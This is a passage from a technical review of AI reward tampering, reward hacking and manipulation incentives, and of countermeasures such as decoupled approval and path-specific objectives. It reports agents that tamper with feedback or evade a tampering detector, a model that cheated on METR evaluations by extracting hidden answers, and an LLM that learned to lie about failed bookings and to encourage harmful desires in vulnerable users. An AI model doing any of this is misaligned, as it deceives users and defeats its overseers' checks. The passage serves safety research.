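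They call this kind of learning *riggable*. A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent's policy π makes no difference to the reward function it can expect to learn. Formally,

Σ_h P(h | π) E[R | h]

must be the same for every policy, where h is a complete history and E[R | h] is the average of the reward functions that the agent might learn from it. The same must hold from any point partway through a history.

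*Uninfluenceable* learning meets a stronger condition. The reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the history only provides evidence about those facts. For instance, if the parents always agree, the child learns the same thing from either.

Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. In one example, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays in a chess match, and the agent is meant to earn a point if that side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it earns the point if its side loses. Whether or not it swaps, it has an equal chance of being rewarded for a White win or a Black win, so the process is unriggable. The agent still swaps because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

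Armstrong and colleagues prove that uninfluenceable learning is always unriggable. They also prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. The counterpart also has the same optimal behaviour, so some uninfluenceable process must lead the chess agent to swap its goals too. Its reward functions would be odd, such as 1.5 times the reward for a white win minus half the reward for a black win. Designers therefore still have to choose sensible reward functions, even when the learning process is uninfluenceable.

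Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to build uninfluenceable learning. In one, *direct learning*, the score depends on the intended reward function itself, which the agent can't affect, and the user's feedback is only evidence about that function. The feedback then affects the score only through the agent's own later actions. The agent's only incentive concerning the feedback is to make it more informative, so in the gridworld it goes straight to the user. The design requires that the feedback have no direct effect on the world or the score and be informative only about the intended reward.

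The agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn from experience how feedback depends on that reward. The designers have to specify the relationship. If they leave out the possibility that the agent has pressured the user, the agent will treat a forced answer as an honest one. An incentive to get more information can also be harmful in itself, for example if it leads the agent to interrogate the user.

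The other design, the *counterfactual reward function*, scores the agent's actual behavior with the reward function that would have been in force if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. The agent can still change the real reward function, but that function is no longer used to compute the score. Later work treats designs that remove an influence in this way as cases of a path-specific objective. Everitt and colleagues require the same three assumptions as for the TI-considering agent. The agent must also be able to predict how the user would have behaved under the safe policy. A drawback is that the agent may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under that policy.

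Armstrong and colleagues tested this design with Q-learning in a small gridworld version of the career example. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, and the father is closer than the mother. Under the safe policy, the agent walks to the mother, so her answer determines the correct goal.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner does | Its estimated return | Its true return | Counterfactual learner's return |
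|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, each answer equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the ordinary learner wastes four steps getting an answer it could have predicted, when it would do better under either reward function to go straight to the money. In the second case, it avoids asking because an answer would commit it to the goal that gives less reward.

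In practice, uninfluenceable learning requires designers to settle much of the learning process in advance because, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, a process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Everitt and colleagues propose a compromise in which the agent learns by an uninfluenceable process but is TI-ignoring about changes to that process. People could then replace the process if it turned out badly, and the agent would have no incentive to stop them.

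### When the agent can fake what the reward function sees

None of these designs prevents an agent from falsifying the reward function's inputs. In a variant of the gridworld, the agent sees only a few tiles and can, in effect, tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. If Θᴼ is the relationship between the world and the camera image O, the path is

A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂.

If the agent and the reward function share a camera, the pictures also hide things the agent needs to see, which weakens its incentive to fool the reward function. With separate cameras, the agent can fool the reward function without blocking its own view.

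Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that the reward should depend on the agent's *beliefs*, its internal summary of everything it has seen and done. This removes the direct arrow from the image to the reward. An agent that remembers taping up a picture need not believe that the picture is a diamond. But it might gain by changing the predictive model that forms its beliefs, so the distinction between TI-considering and TI-ignoring agents applies again. A TI-considering agent may have an incentive to preserve its model, while a TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to influence its model as long as the model is private and the reward function is fixed.

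Belief-based rewards work only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent's observations sometimes reveal whether it has done the task. If the observations never reveal this, learning to predict them gives the agent no reason to represent progress on the task.

A *history-based* reward depends on the full record of observations and actions. It removes no path from the causal influence diagram, but it can ensure that the agent gains nothing by tampering. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, the designers could reward the agent only while its record matches that policy exactly. This proves that a suitable reward function exists, but the method has little practical use because anyone who could write that function could program the policy directly.

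Combining belief-based rewards with TI-ignoring optimisation removes the incentive for all these kinds of tampering, if all the assumptions hold. Everitt and colleagues support this with diagrams and pseudo-code, and leave experiments to others.

### Asking about an action the agent did not take

*Decoupled approval* changes the update rule but not the supervisor's feedback. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) starts with an agent that learns myopically from a supervisor's approval, much as in MONA. Normally the supervisor rates the action the agent has just taken, so if that action corrupts the rating, the update rewards the corruption.

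A decoupled agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It executes one, asks the supervisor to rate the other, and updates only the probability of the rated action. Suppose that working deserves a rating of 1 and tampering a rating of 0, that tampering adds 10 to any rating that arrives on the same step, and that the agent chooses each action half the time. Ordinary approval training gives working a rating of 1 and tampering a rating of 10. With decoupling, the agent has a 50% chance of actually tampering whichever action it asks about, so both ratings rise by an average of 5. Working then averages 6 and tampering 5, which preserves the true difference of 1.

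The general proof takes one line. Let δ(s, k) be the true rating and c_{s′} the corruption in the next state, s′. The expected policy-gradient update is

E[(δ(s, k) + c_{s′}) ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c_{s′}] E[∇ log π(k | s)].

The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1. The remaining term is the update the agent would have made without corruption. Separating c_{s′} from the gradient is valid only because k is independent of the executed action, which determines s′. In ordinary approval training, k is the executed action.

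Uesato and colleagues prove that, for a Q-learning version, the differences between Q-values converge to the differences between true ratings. The algorithm must correct for requesting feedback on some actions more often than others. Without this correction, they found a case in which it converged to tampering. The feedback function was the same with and without the correction, so examining that function alone would not have revealed the incentive.

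Both proofs assume that corruption adds the same amount to the rating of every action the agent might ask about. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for *self-aggrandising* actions, which raise only their own ratings. For example, an assistant might persuade its user that persuasion is helpful. If tampering added 10 only to ratings of tampering, and the agent tampered with probability p, the average rating would be 10p for tampering and 1 for working. Training would then discourage tampering if p were below 0.1 and encourage it if p were higher. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling may still work when such actions are rare enough, but they have not proved it.

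### Results in REALab

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world with no secure reward channel. The world stores each piece of feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. Moving one block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other corrupts all later readings.

Uesato and colleagues trained agents there to collect apples. Small apples are worth 1. A large apple behind a locked door is worth 10, and collecting it ends the episode. They counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

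| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning, no correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
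| Secure access to the true reward | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement appeared with the switch to approval, before any decoupling. The ordinary approval agents didn't seek out blocks, but they used those they came across while collecting apples. This behavior fits the diagram for myopic training. Decoupling then reduced tampering by a further 12 to 14 percentage points. With policy gradients, the tampering rate fell to that of an agent that had nothing to gain from the blocks.

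The detector caught every episode with tampering when tested on a separate agent that hadn't trained against it. The agent that trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector. Uesato and colleagues suggest combining detection with designs like decoupling, so that undetected tampering at least earns the agent nothing.

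These results come from two training runs per method. The ratings came from a network that had already learned the task from the true reward, so they were far more accurate than a person's would be. People may find decoupled ratings harder to give, because they have to imagine what an unexecuted action would have led to. Decoupling did help even though collisions between blocks probably violate the assumption that corruption affects all ratings equally.

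### Reward hacking in language models

Recent experiments on language models provide plenty of evidence of reward hacking but much less of tampering in the strict sense. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the AI Safety Gridworlds into text. The Tomato Watering gridworld contains a bucket that makes every tomato look watered, a form of input tampering. Without training on the task, GPT-5-mini earned an observed reward of 13.26 but scored 3.41 on a hidden measure of tomatoes actually watered. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both.

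The prompts didn't state the goal, so confusion may partly explain a gap between the two scores. In another gridworld, a Qwen model seemed to accept interruption, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) on the observed reward. Training widened the gap between observed and hidden reward, and finer credit assignment didn't close it. Tomato Watering wasn't one of the four training environments, so this result doesn't show whether training teaches a model to falsify its inputs.

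*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) comes closer to reward-function tampering by giving a model write access to its own evaluator during training. It presents this as a stress test and notes that production coding systems are not typically set up this way, since developers can restrict access to the tests. In the diagram, restricting access cuts A₁ → Θ₂ directly, but this relies on the restriction holding.

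Other work bears on whether the reward or the learning procedure is responsible for hacking. To study the effect of reinforcement learning, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on identical tasks and finds substantially more hacking in R1-Zero. That comparison can't separate the reward from the update rule, because the two models' training differed in both. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) changes only the update rule. It keeps changes to the model's parameters close to directions taken from a clean reference, and reports that this substantially delays hacking. The delay suggests that the update rule affects how soon a model finds a hack, though the hack still earns reward.

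Hacking has also become common enough to distort measurements of what models can do. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, and in others it packed exploits into intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. The estimate depends on how METR counts such attempts:

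| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Part of the problem is that only five of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

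The two examples are closer to stealing the answers than to changing the grader, so they are reward hacking but not clearly reward tampering. They also come from a finished model, and METR believes prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats, so the examples can't show which part of training was responsible. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so visible, and credited OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning. It would worry more if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to hide it. The REALab agent that trained against a detector did something similar on a small scale.

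No one appears to have published a trial of current-reward-function optimisation, uninfluenceable learning, belief-based rewards or decoupled approval on a model of this size. The closest test applied MONA to Gemini 1.5 Flash in two-step tasks. Decoupled approval looks the easiest to add to existing training code, since it needs only a second sampled action and a rating for it. But the reward for coding tasks usually comes from running the code, and a test suite can't rate a command that nobody has run. Developers could run the second command in a separate copy of the environment, but a command that tampers with the tests there would corrupt its own rating.

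## Can an agent be trained not to use people's beliefs and preferences as a means?

Developers can train an agent with a *path-specific objective*, which scores each action as if people's beliefs had developed as they would have under some default action. The agent gets no credit for changing those beliefs, so it has no reason to manipulate people. But it may still change their beliefs as a side effect of doing something else.

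### Delicate states

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of the world *delicate* if it is both subtle, meaning designers struggle to specify a reward for it, and manipulable, meaning deliberate influence can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs may be delicate in this sense. Few engineers would want to specify which beliefs to reward. Leaving beliefs out of the reward does not help either, because the reward counts clicks, which beliefs affect.

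A state can be subtle for other reasons too. If the state is the program that computes the reward, an agent that alters it may also escape the penalty for doing so. The law may forbid an incentive to influence the state, as when traders must not deliberately manipulate an asset's market price. Designers may also want to keep roles separate, as when judges apply the law without considering the political consequences.

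Whether the method makes an agent safe also depends on *stability*. A delicate state is stable if an agent with no incentive to influence it is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right spots but stays shut when used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and are subject to many competing influences. One example of harm is enough to show that a state is unstable, but nobody has a general way to prove stability.

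The formal setting is an MDP whose state has two parts, a delicate part Z_t and a robust part S_t. For a recommender, Z_t might be users' opinions and S_t how often they visit. Each action affects both parts, each part affects the other at the next step, and both affect the reward. The diagram therefore admits an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on both.

### Cutting a path out of the score

The objective builds on the *path-specific effect*, which Pearl defined in 2001. It compares an action a with a reference action ā, but lets the difference between them travel only along chosen arrows. Each variable keeps its usual function f and exogenous value ε. Inputs along the chosen arrows carry the effects of a, while inputs along the other arrows take the values they would have had under ā:

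f̄ = f(inputs on chosen arrows, inputs on other arrows as under ā, ε).

In the earlier click-rate example, political posts win under ordinary training only because they polarise users. If the apolitical post is the default, and we cut the arrow from post to opinion but keep the arrow from post to clicks, opinion stays at the neutral value that the apolitical post would have produced. Neutral users click more on apolitical posts, so those posts win by 0.4 to 0.2.

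With many steps, the score of an action A_t also depends on what the agent does later. Farquhar and colleagues fill in a policy π for the later actions, which turns the problem into a single decision. Their Proposition 1 concerns the diagram G′ that remains after we cut every arrow into later delicate states from actions and from robust states. These are the arrows A_{t′} → Z_{t′+1} and S_{t′} → Z_{t′+1} for all t′ ≥ t. The proposition has two parts:

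- G′ admits no ICI on any later delicate state.
- Apart from a constant, the path-specific objective for action a equals U_{π, a, Z_ā}, the utility when the agent takes a and then follows π while the delicate state takes the values it would have had under ā.

The first part follows from the path criterion, because G′ has no directed path from the action to any later delicate state. For the second part, every cut arrow leads into a delicate state, so each function that depends on Z now receives Z_ā, while all other inputs respond to a as usual. The path-specific effect is the utility in this mixed world minus the utility under the default. The default utility is the same for every action, so dropping it doesn't change the ranking. In the example, the effects are 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 for political posts and 0 for apolitical ones, and adding back 0.4 gives the two scores above.

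Cutting only the direct arrow from action to opinion would not be enough, because the agent could encourage people to visit more often, and the extra visits could shift their opinions.

The proposition holds for any default action, including a bad one. If the default were the political post, posts would be scored as if opinion were polarised, and political posts would score higher, 0.6 to 0.1. The agent would still have no instrumental control incentive (ICI) on opinion, yet it would polarise everyone, so designers need a default they trust.

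### Estimating what would have happened

The score combines the consequences of one action with the beliefs that would have followed another, and these never occur together. For effects that take a single step, designers can estimate the score by experiment. They can measure the opinions that follow the default post and how users with each opinion respond to every post, then combine the averages.

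This fails over several steps. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl showed in 2005 that the obstacle is a variable that the action affects and that in turn affects the outcome along both a kept path and a cut path. In the delicate MDP, the next robust state S₁ is such a variable. It affects later reward directly, along the kept path, and through later opinions, along the cut path. Computing the score requires the value of S₁ under action a for the kept path and its value under action ā for the cut path, in the same person.

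An invented example shows how much this can matter. A site shows each user a post about sport or politics. The user's mood then determines their outlook, and they click on the next post if mood and outlook match. Under the first hypothesis, posts don't affect mood, and half the users are cheerful whichever post they see. Under the second, sport cheers up half the users and depresses the rest, while politics has the opposite effect on each user. Under both hypotheses, every experiment would show that half the users are cheerful after either post and that everyone clicks. Now suppose we show politics but hold each user's outlook at what it would have been after sport. Under the first hypothesis, everyone still clicks, so the score is 1. Under the second, no user's mood matches their outlook, so nobody clicks and the score is 0.

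A simulator avoids the problem because designers can replay an episode with a different action. For real users, designers need further assumptions. Carey points to a 2022 paper by Micah Carroll and colleagues that gives assumptions for inferring a user's hidden opinions from gradual shifts in behaviour, and then inferring their hypothetical clicks from those opinions.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three substitutes for the true Z_ā:

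| Substitute | Delicate state used in the score | What designers need |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | The state that would develop under a trusted policy | A good simulation of the whole system |
| State baseline | The state given by a rule for how it usually changes | Knowledge of its natural course |
| Fixed state | Its present or initial value | A record of that value, and little expected change |

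The substitute must not depend on anything the action affects, because that would restore the causal path that was cut. For example, if a recommender estimated users' "undisturbed" opinions from a survey they answered after reading the posts it recommended, it could raise its score by shifting their answers. The substitute should also not depend on the policy being trained, because the standard convergence proofs would then no longer apply.

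Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a frozen preference model, which is a fixed-state substitute. In the click-rate example it gives the same 0.4 and 0.2, because the default leaves users neutral. It differs from a policy baseline when people would have changed by themselves. Suppose a reader would have taken up chess this year whatever the site showed. A frozen model would keep predicting that chess posts bore them, while a good policy baseline would let the interest develop.

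A frozen model is simpler to build than a simulation, but a person's original opinions are hard to infer from clicks they made after seeing earlier posts. Carey and colleagues suggested learning the model from users who each saw only one post. Koen Holtman, whose counterfactual planning uses a similar construction, objected that this would leave little useful training data.

Farquhar and colleagues also describe several earlier proposals as special cases of their own:

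| Earlier proposal | Equivalent substitute | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled approval | Policy baseline | Draws the baseline action from the policy in training |
| Counterfactual reward function | Policy baseline | Assumes the reward function cannot directly affect the rest of the state |
| Current-reward-function optimisation | Fixed state | Freezes the reward function, not a person's preferences |
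| Context swapping | Roughly a policy baseline | Reuses copies of the environment that drift apart |
| Taylor's 2016 proposal to ignore one channel | A distribution from some natural decision | Has no robust state and mostly covers single decisions |

Each of these proposals stops an agent from gaining through its influence on some part of the world, and each is safe only if that part is stable. Farquhar and colleagues say that earlier work had not acknowledged this assumption. A reward program on an isolated server is more plausibly stable than a person's tastes, so the assumption is probably less of a problem for the tampering designs than for a recommender.

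### A blocked path and a drifting audience

The first experiment is a small decision problem in which an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can get past only by pushing them into the river. The person's position is the delicate state. To judge the results, Farquhar and colleagues also calculated an "oracle" return, which the agent never received, that subtracts 11 for pushing the person.

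| Agent | What it does | Ordinary return | Oracle return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, 10% random actions | Takes the long way unless the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The path-specific agent scores its plans as if the person stayed on the path, so it places no value on the short way. In the last row, a random action sometimes pushes the person in, and the agent then observes the new position and takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues count this as an advantage over an agent that never uses the short way, because the path-specific agent responds to the actual state of the world.

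The payoffs also show that indifference is weak. Without discounting, barging and then taking the long way would score 1 too, because the score is calculated as if the person were still on the path. The agent has no reason to barge, but unless delay lowers its score, it has no reason to avoid barging either.

The second experiment reuses Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, whose articles change both what users are interested in and how often they return. Farquhar and colleagues treated interests as delicate and loyalty as robust, reasoning that a service may fairly win loyalty by being good. They ran 2,000 steps with 100 random seeds and changed the score the outer loop used to choose which recommenders to copy.

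Each substitute supplied different interests for that score:

- The fixed state used the interests that users had at the start.
- The policy baseline simulated how interests would change if the site chose articles at random.
- The state baseline assumed that each user type's favourite topic became slightly more popular at every step.

All three reduced the change in users' interests by the end of training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and no appreciable effect on loyalty. The policy baseline did slightly better than the other two, and none added more than 15% to training time.

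Context swapping looked better at first because it slowed learning, and recommenders that predict clicks badly change their users less. Later, it made the recommenders more accurate than the other methods did, and users' interests drifted further.

Users' interests drifted under the path-specific objectives too. They drifted even when the site chose articles at random, because in this simulation seeing a topic always makes users like it more. An accurate recommender speeds up the drift by repeatedly showing people the same topics, whether or not it has an incentive to change their interests. Because users' interests are not stable here, removing the incentive could not make the system safe. Farquhar and colleagues did not claim to know which interests users ought to have, so they had no oracle score for this experiment.

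### Side effects that look like manipulation

Suppose neutral users clicked on political posts at a rate of 0.5 instead of 0.2. With opinion held at neutral, political posts would have a higher click rate than apolitical ones (0.5 versus 0.4). The agent would show political posts and polarise every user, as it does under ordinary training. Its users would be no better off, even though the agent would have no ICI on opinion.

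Real recommenders may well face cases like this. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018) simulates a user whose opinions respond to what a system recommends. In most runs, the user's opinions end up more extreme than their initial prejudices, and this polarisation is closely linked to the gain in click-through rate. If the same posts get clicks and polarise people, a system using a score that ignores polarisation will often choose them anyway.

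Some field evidence also counts against treating political beliefs as stable. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports an experiment around the 2024 US elections in which some participants had an incentive to start following progressive creators. Their policy preferences became more progressive and their partisan preferences also shifted, but their political participation did not change. The creators may have meant to persuade, so the result is partly evidence about manipulability. But a recommender that suggested these creators only because they were entertaining could cause the same shift without any incentive to do so.

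Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, raise a different difficulty. A mobile game chooses each new player's first opponent and profits when players buy expensive weapons. A player who loses to an opponent with a flashy mace overrates the mace and buys one, though a cheaper sword is just as good. To stop this, the designers score the choice of opponent as if the player's *ranking* of weapons had not changed. But the match also teaches the player how to use the winner's weapon:

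| Opponent's weapon | Player's ranking | Player's skill | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sword | Unchanged | Sword | Sword |
| Mace | Overrates the mace | Mace | Mace |
| Mace, with the ranking held fixed | Unchanged | Mace | Never observed |

The agent has to guess the last entry. If it attributes purchases to rankings, it predicts a sword and gains nothing from the manipulative match. If it attributes them to skill, it predicts a mace and continues as before. Both explanations fit the data perfectly because ranking and skill have *mutual information*, meaning that knowing one helps predict the other. More data may include a few players with this rare combination, but they may be unusual in other ways. One might be an artist who ignores the rankings and buys the mace for its looks, and the agent would then treat everyone based on that artist's behavior.

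The diagrams' developers agreed that an agent may influence a variable on which it has no control incentive. They had just renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive" to separate deliberate control from side effects. Armstrong answered that the danger was greater than the term "side effect" suggests, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose.

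He seems right about the behaviour, but its cause is a poor estimate of a counterfactual. A simulator that could set ranking and skill separately would fill in the missing entry, and the fix would then work if purchases really depended on ranking. With data from real players, the designers would have to assume the value of that entry.

They could also treat skill as delicate and hold it fixed. Holtman points out that each further variable they remove makes the agent less able to pursue purchases at all, and that choosing opponents at random would be a simpler way to get the same result.

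Holtman also gives an example in which the method helps. A site suggests five posts in turn, and a user who does not click on one leaves. Users click on each cat post with probability 0.5. They click on a first panda post with probability 0.4, but anyone who does becomes a panda enthusiast and clicks on all the rest. Five panda posts earn 5 × 0.4 = 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts earn 0.97. The path-specific score holds opinions at their original values, which reduces the panda posts' average to 0.66, so the agent shows cats. The panda posts had earned more only because they changed the user.

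Farquhar and colleagues (2022) accept the objection and make stability an explicit requirement. They leave the study of "incentivised side effects" to future work and think path-specific agents could be useful test subjects for it.

### Penalising the change itself

An impact incentive exists whenever optimal behaviour moves a variable away from a baseline, so it covers the cases that an ICI misses. Designers can limit this movement by penalising the agent for the distance between users' actual and baseline opinions. When neutral users click on political posts at a rate of 0.5, a penalty of more than 0.1 for each polarised user makes the path-specific agent choose apolitical posts.

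As Carey points out, this penalty gives the agent an ICI on opinion again, because the agent gains by keeping opinions near the baseline. Designers may want this incentive. If politically motivated creators are drawing users towards extremism, the penalty gives the recommender a reason to suppress their posts, whereas a path-specific objective does not. But the same penalty would discourage the recommender from letting users develop new interests. Carey therefore prefers path-specific objectives when the concern is deliberate manipulation, and impact penalties when designers have a clear specification of how the variable should behave.

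The penalty can also be easier to estimate if designers base it on the distance between the overall distributions of opinion under two policies. They can estimate both distributions with ordinary experiments, without knowing what any particular user would have believed under the other policy.

### Which version of a person should count?

If preferences are held at a default value, the agent is trained to satisfy those preferences even if the person comes to want something else. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies this problem in an MDP where the user's reward function can change and the agent can influence it. In one example, an AI system can expose a user, Bob, to conspiracy theories. At first he would rate this at −100, but exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates further exposure at 100. An agent that maximises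 Bob's ratings as they come in will expose him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on engagement have roughly this objective.

A path-specific agent that used Bob's original preferences as the default would leave him alone, because it would score every later exposure at −100 too. But if Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when training began, each exposure would immediately earn 100. That reward would not depend on any later change in his beliefs, so cutting the paths that run through such changes would not remove it.

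Scoring everything by a person's initial preferences can also cause what Carroll and colleagues call *reward lock-in*. They imagine a therapy chatbot trained on a model of what its user, Charlie, wants now. If he approves of unhealthy ways of thinking, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. A frozen preference model carries the same risk, and a policy baseline lessens it only if the simulation predicts how Charlie would have changed.

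Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for people whose preferences change. Each either permits influence that seems undesirable or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only optimal behaviour. They also show that the influence can look welcome when the same mathematics describes a different situation, so the formal model alone may not be enough to decide which objective is right. Choosing the default is therefore an ethical decision, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge the same about choosing which states to call delicate.

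### Manipulation learned from user feedback

Language models can learn to manipulate people when training rewards them for users' approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already had safety training and began with almost no harmful behaviour in most settings. Within a few rounds it had learned different tactics in each of four settings:

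| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful desire, such as drug use | To encourage the desire |
| Booking travel | No mention that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky act | A pleasant experience after the user went ahead | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

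In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users responsive to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their background details and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not differ from the original model's.

Two remedies had limited success. Adding safety data improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. Using a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from training often helped. In the booking setting, however, the trained model stopped lying about bookings and learned to steer users away from making them, which is harder to detect.

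Neither remedy changed what earned approval. A path-specific objective would, though only for some of these behaviours. In the booking setting, a lie earns approval through the path

reply → user's belief about the booking → rating.

If the default reply admits the failure, the score is calculated as if the user believed the booking failed, so the lie gains nothing by changing that belief. In the therapy setting, a user who already wants encouragement rewards it immediately, and the model does not need to change any belief or preference. Holding beliefs and preferences fixed would therefore leave the incentive to encourage the user in place.

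Limiting how far ahead credit reaches would not have prevented these behaviours either, because conversations lasted only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues also tried up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harm did not increase much. The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic. They argue that the 2% result still matters if even a small minority of real users gives this kind of feedback.

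Neither study tried path-specific training on a language model. Farquhar and colleagues trained recommenders that were networks with one layer of 100 units, and Williams and colleagues tested only safety data and filtering. A first trial could use simulated users, because an experimenter can set a simulated user's belief by editing its prompt. But the simulated user would then read a message saying the booking succeeded when its prompt said the booking had failed. Armstrong and Gorman describe this kind of contradictory world, and the user's rating in it might punish the lie, reward it or have some other effect.

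## How well do the diagrams predict what trained systems do?

A diagram that admits an incentive shows only that controlling some variable could affect an agent's score. To predict that a trained system will act on the incentive, we also have to make three assumptions, any of which can fail: its policy is close to optimal, it pursues the utility in the diagram, and the diagram has the right variables and arrows.

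Researchers have compared the diagrams' predictions with the behavior of trained systems mainly on a small scale. Langlois and Everitt used gridworlds in 2021, Farquhar and colleagues used simulated recommenders in 2022, and the MONA tests of 2025 used a language model that acted twice per episode. The predictions mostly held, but the researchers had built these environments themselves, so they knew most of the causal structure.

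### Do language models do their best?

A policy can fall short of the best one because the system lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure the second kind of shortfall. They define a model's *goal-directedness* as

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_random]) / (E[R_able] − E[R_random]).

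Here R_π is the return the model earns, R_random is the return from random actions, and R_able is the return the model would earn if it fully used its abilities. A score of 1 means the model fully uses its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure any block as often as it likes, with a random error of about 10% each time. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose a model estimates heights well enough to build towers averaging 17 cm, but the towers it actually builds average 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

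Everitt and colleagues measured what a model could do by giving it each part of the task separately, such as estimating the height of a single block. They then simulated the towers it would have built given the errors it made on those parts. They also tried harder tasks, in which the model had to build two towers of nearly equal height while the environment replaced 20% of its actions with random ones.

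The tests covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, using three to five blocks and 30 runs per setting. Most models did not use their abilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and started building anyway.

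A diagram of this task would have a path from measuring, through the model's estimates and its choice of blocks, to the height of the tower. Measuring carries no penalty, so the best policy would keep measuring as long as better estimates could improve the choice. The models stopped too early. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped but did not close the gap. The Gemini models generally did better when they worked through the same parts one at a time in a single conversation, so longer conversations were not the main cause.

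However, the models may have been pursuing a different utility. Everitt and colleagues measured goal-directedness only towards the goal in the prompt, and they note that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short or to finish promptly. If so, stopping early might have been a good policy given what training rewarded. The results also cover only models from early 2025, and they exclude reasoning models because these often made up the environment's replies.

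### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

Another way to measure goal-directedness is to ask how much a supposed goal helps us predict what a system does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, call their version *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). For a single decision, they model an agent with utility U by

π_β(d | s) ∝ exp(β E[U | d, s]).

With β = 0 the agent acts at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action. MEG uses the β that best fits the system's behaviour. It is the average log-probability that the fitted model gives to the system's actions, minus the average log-probability that random guessing gives them.

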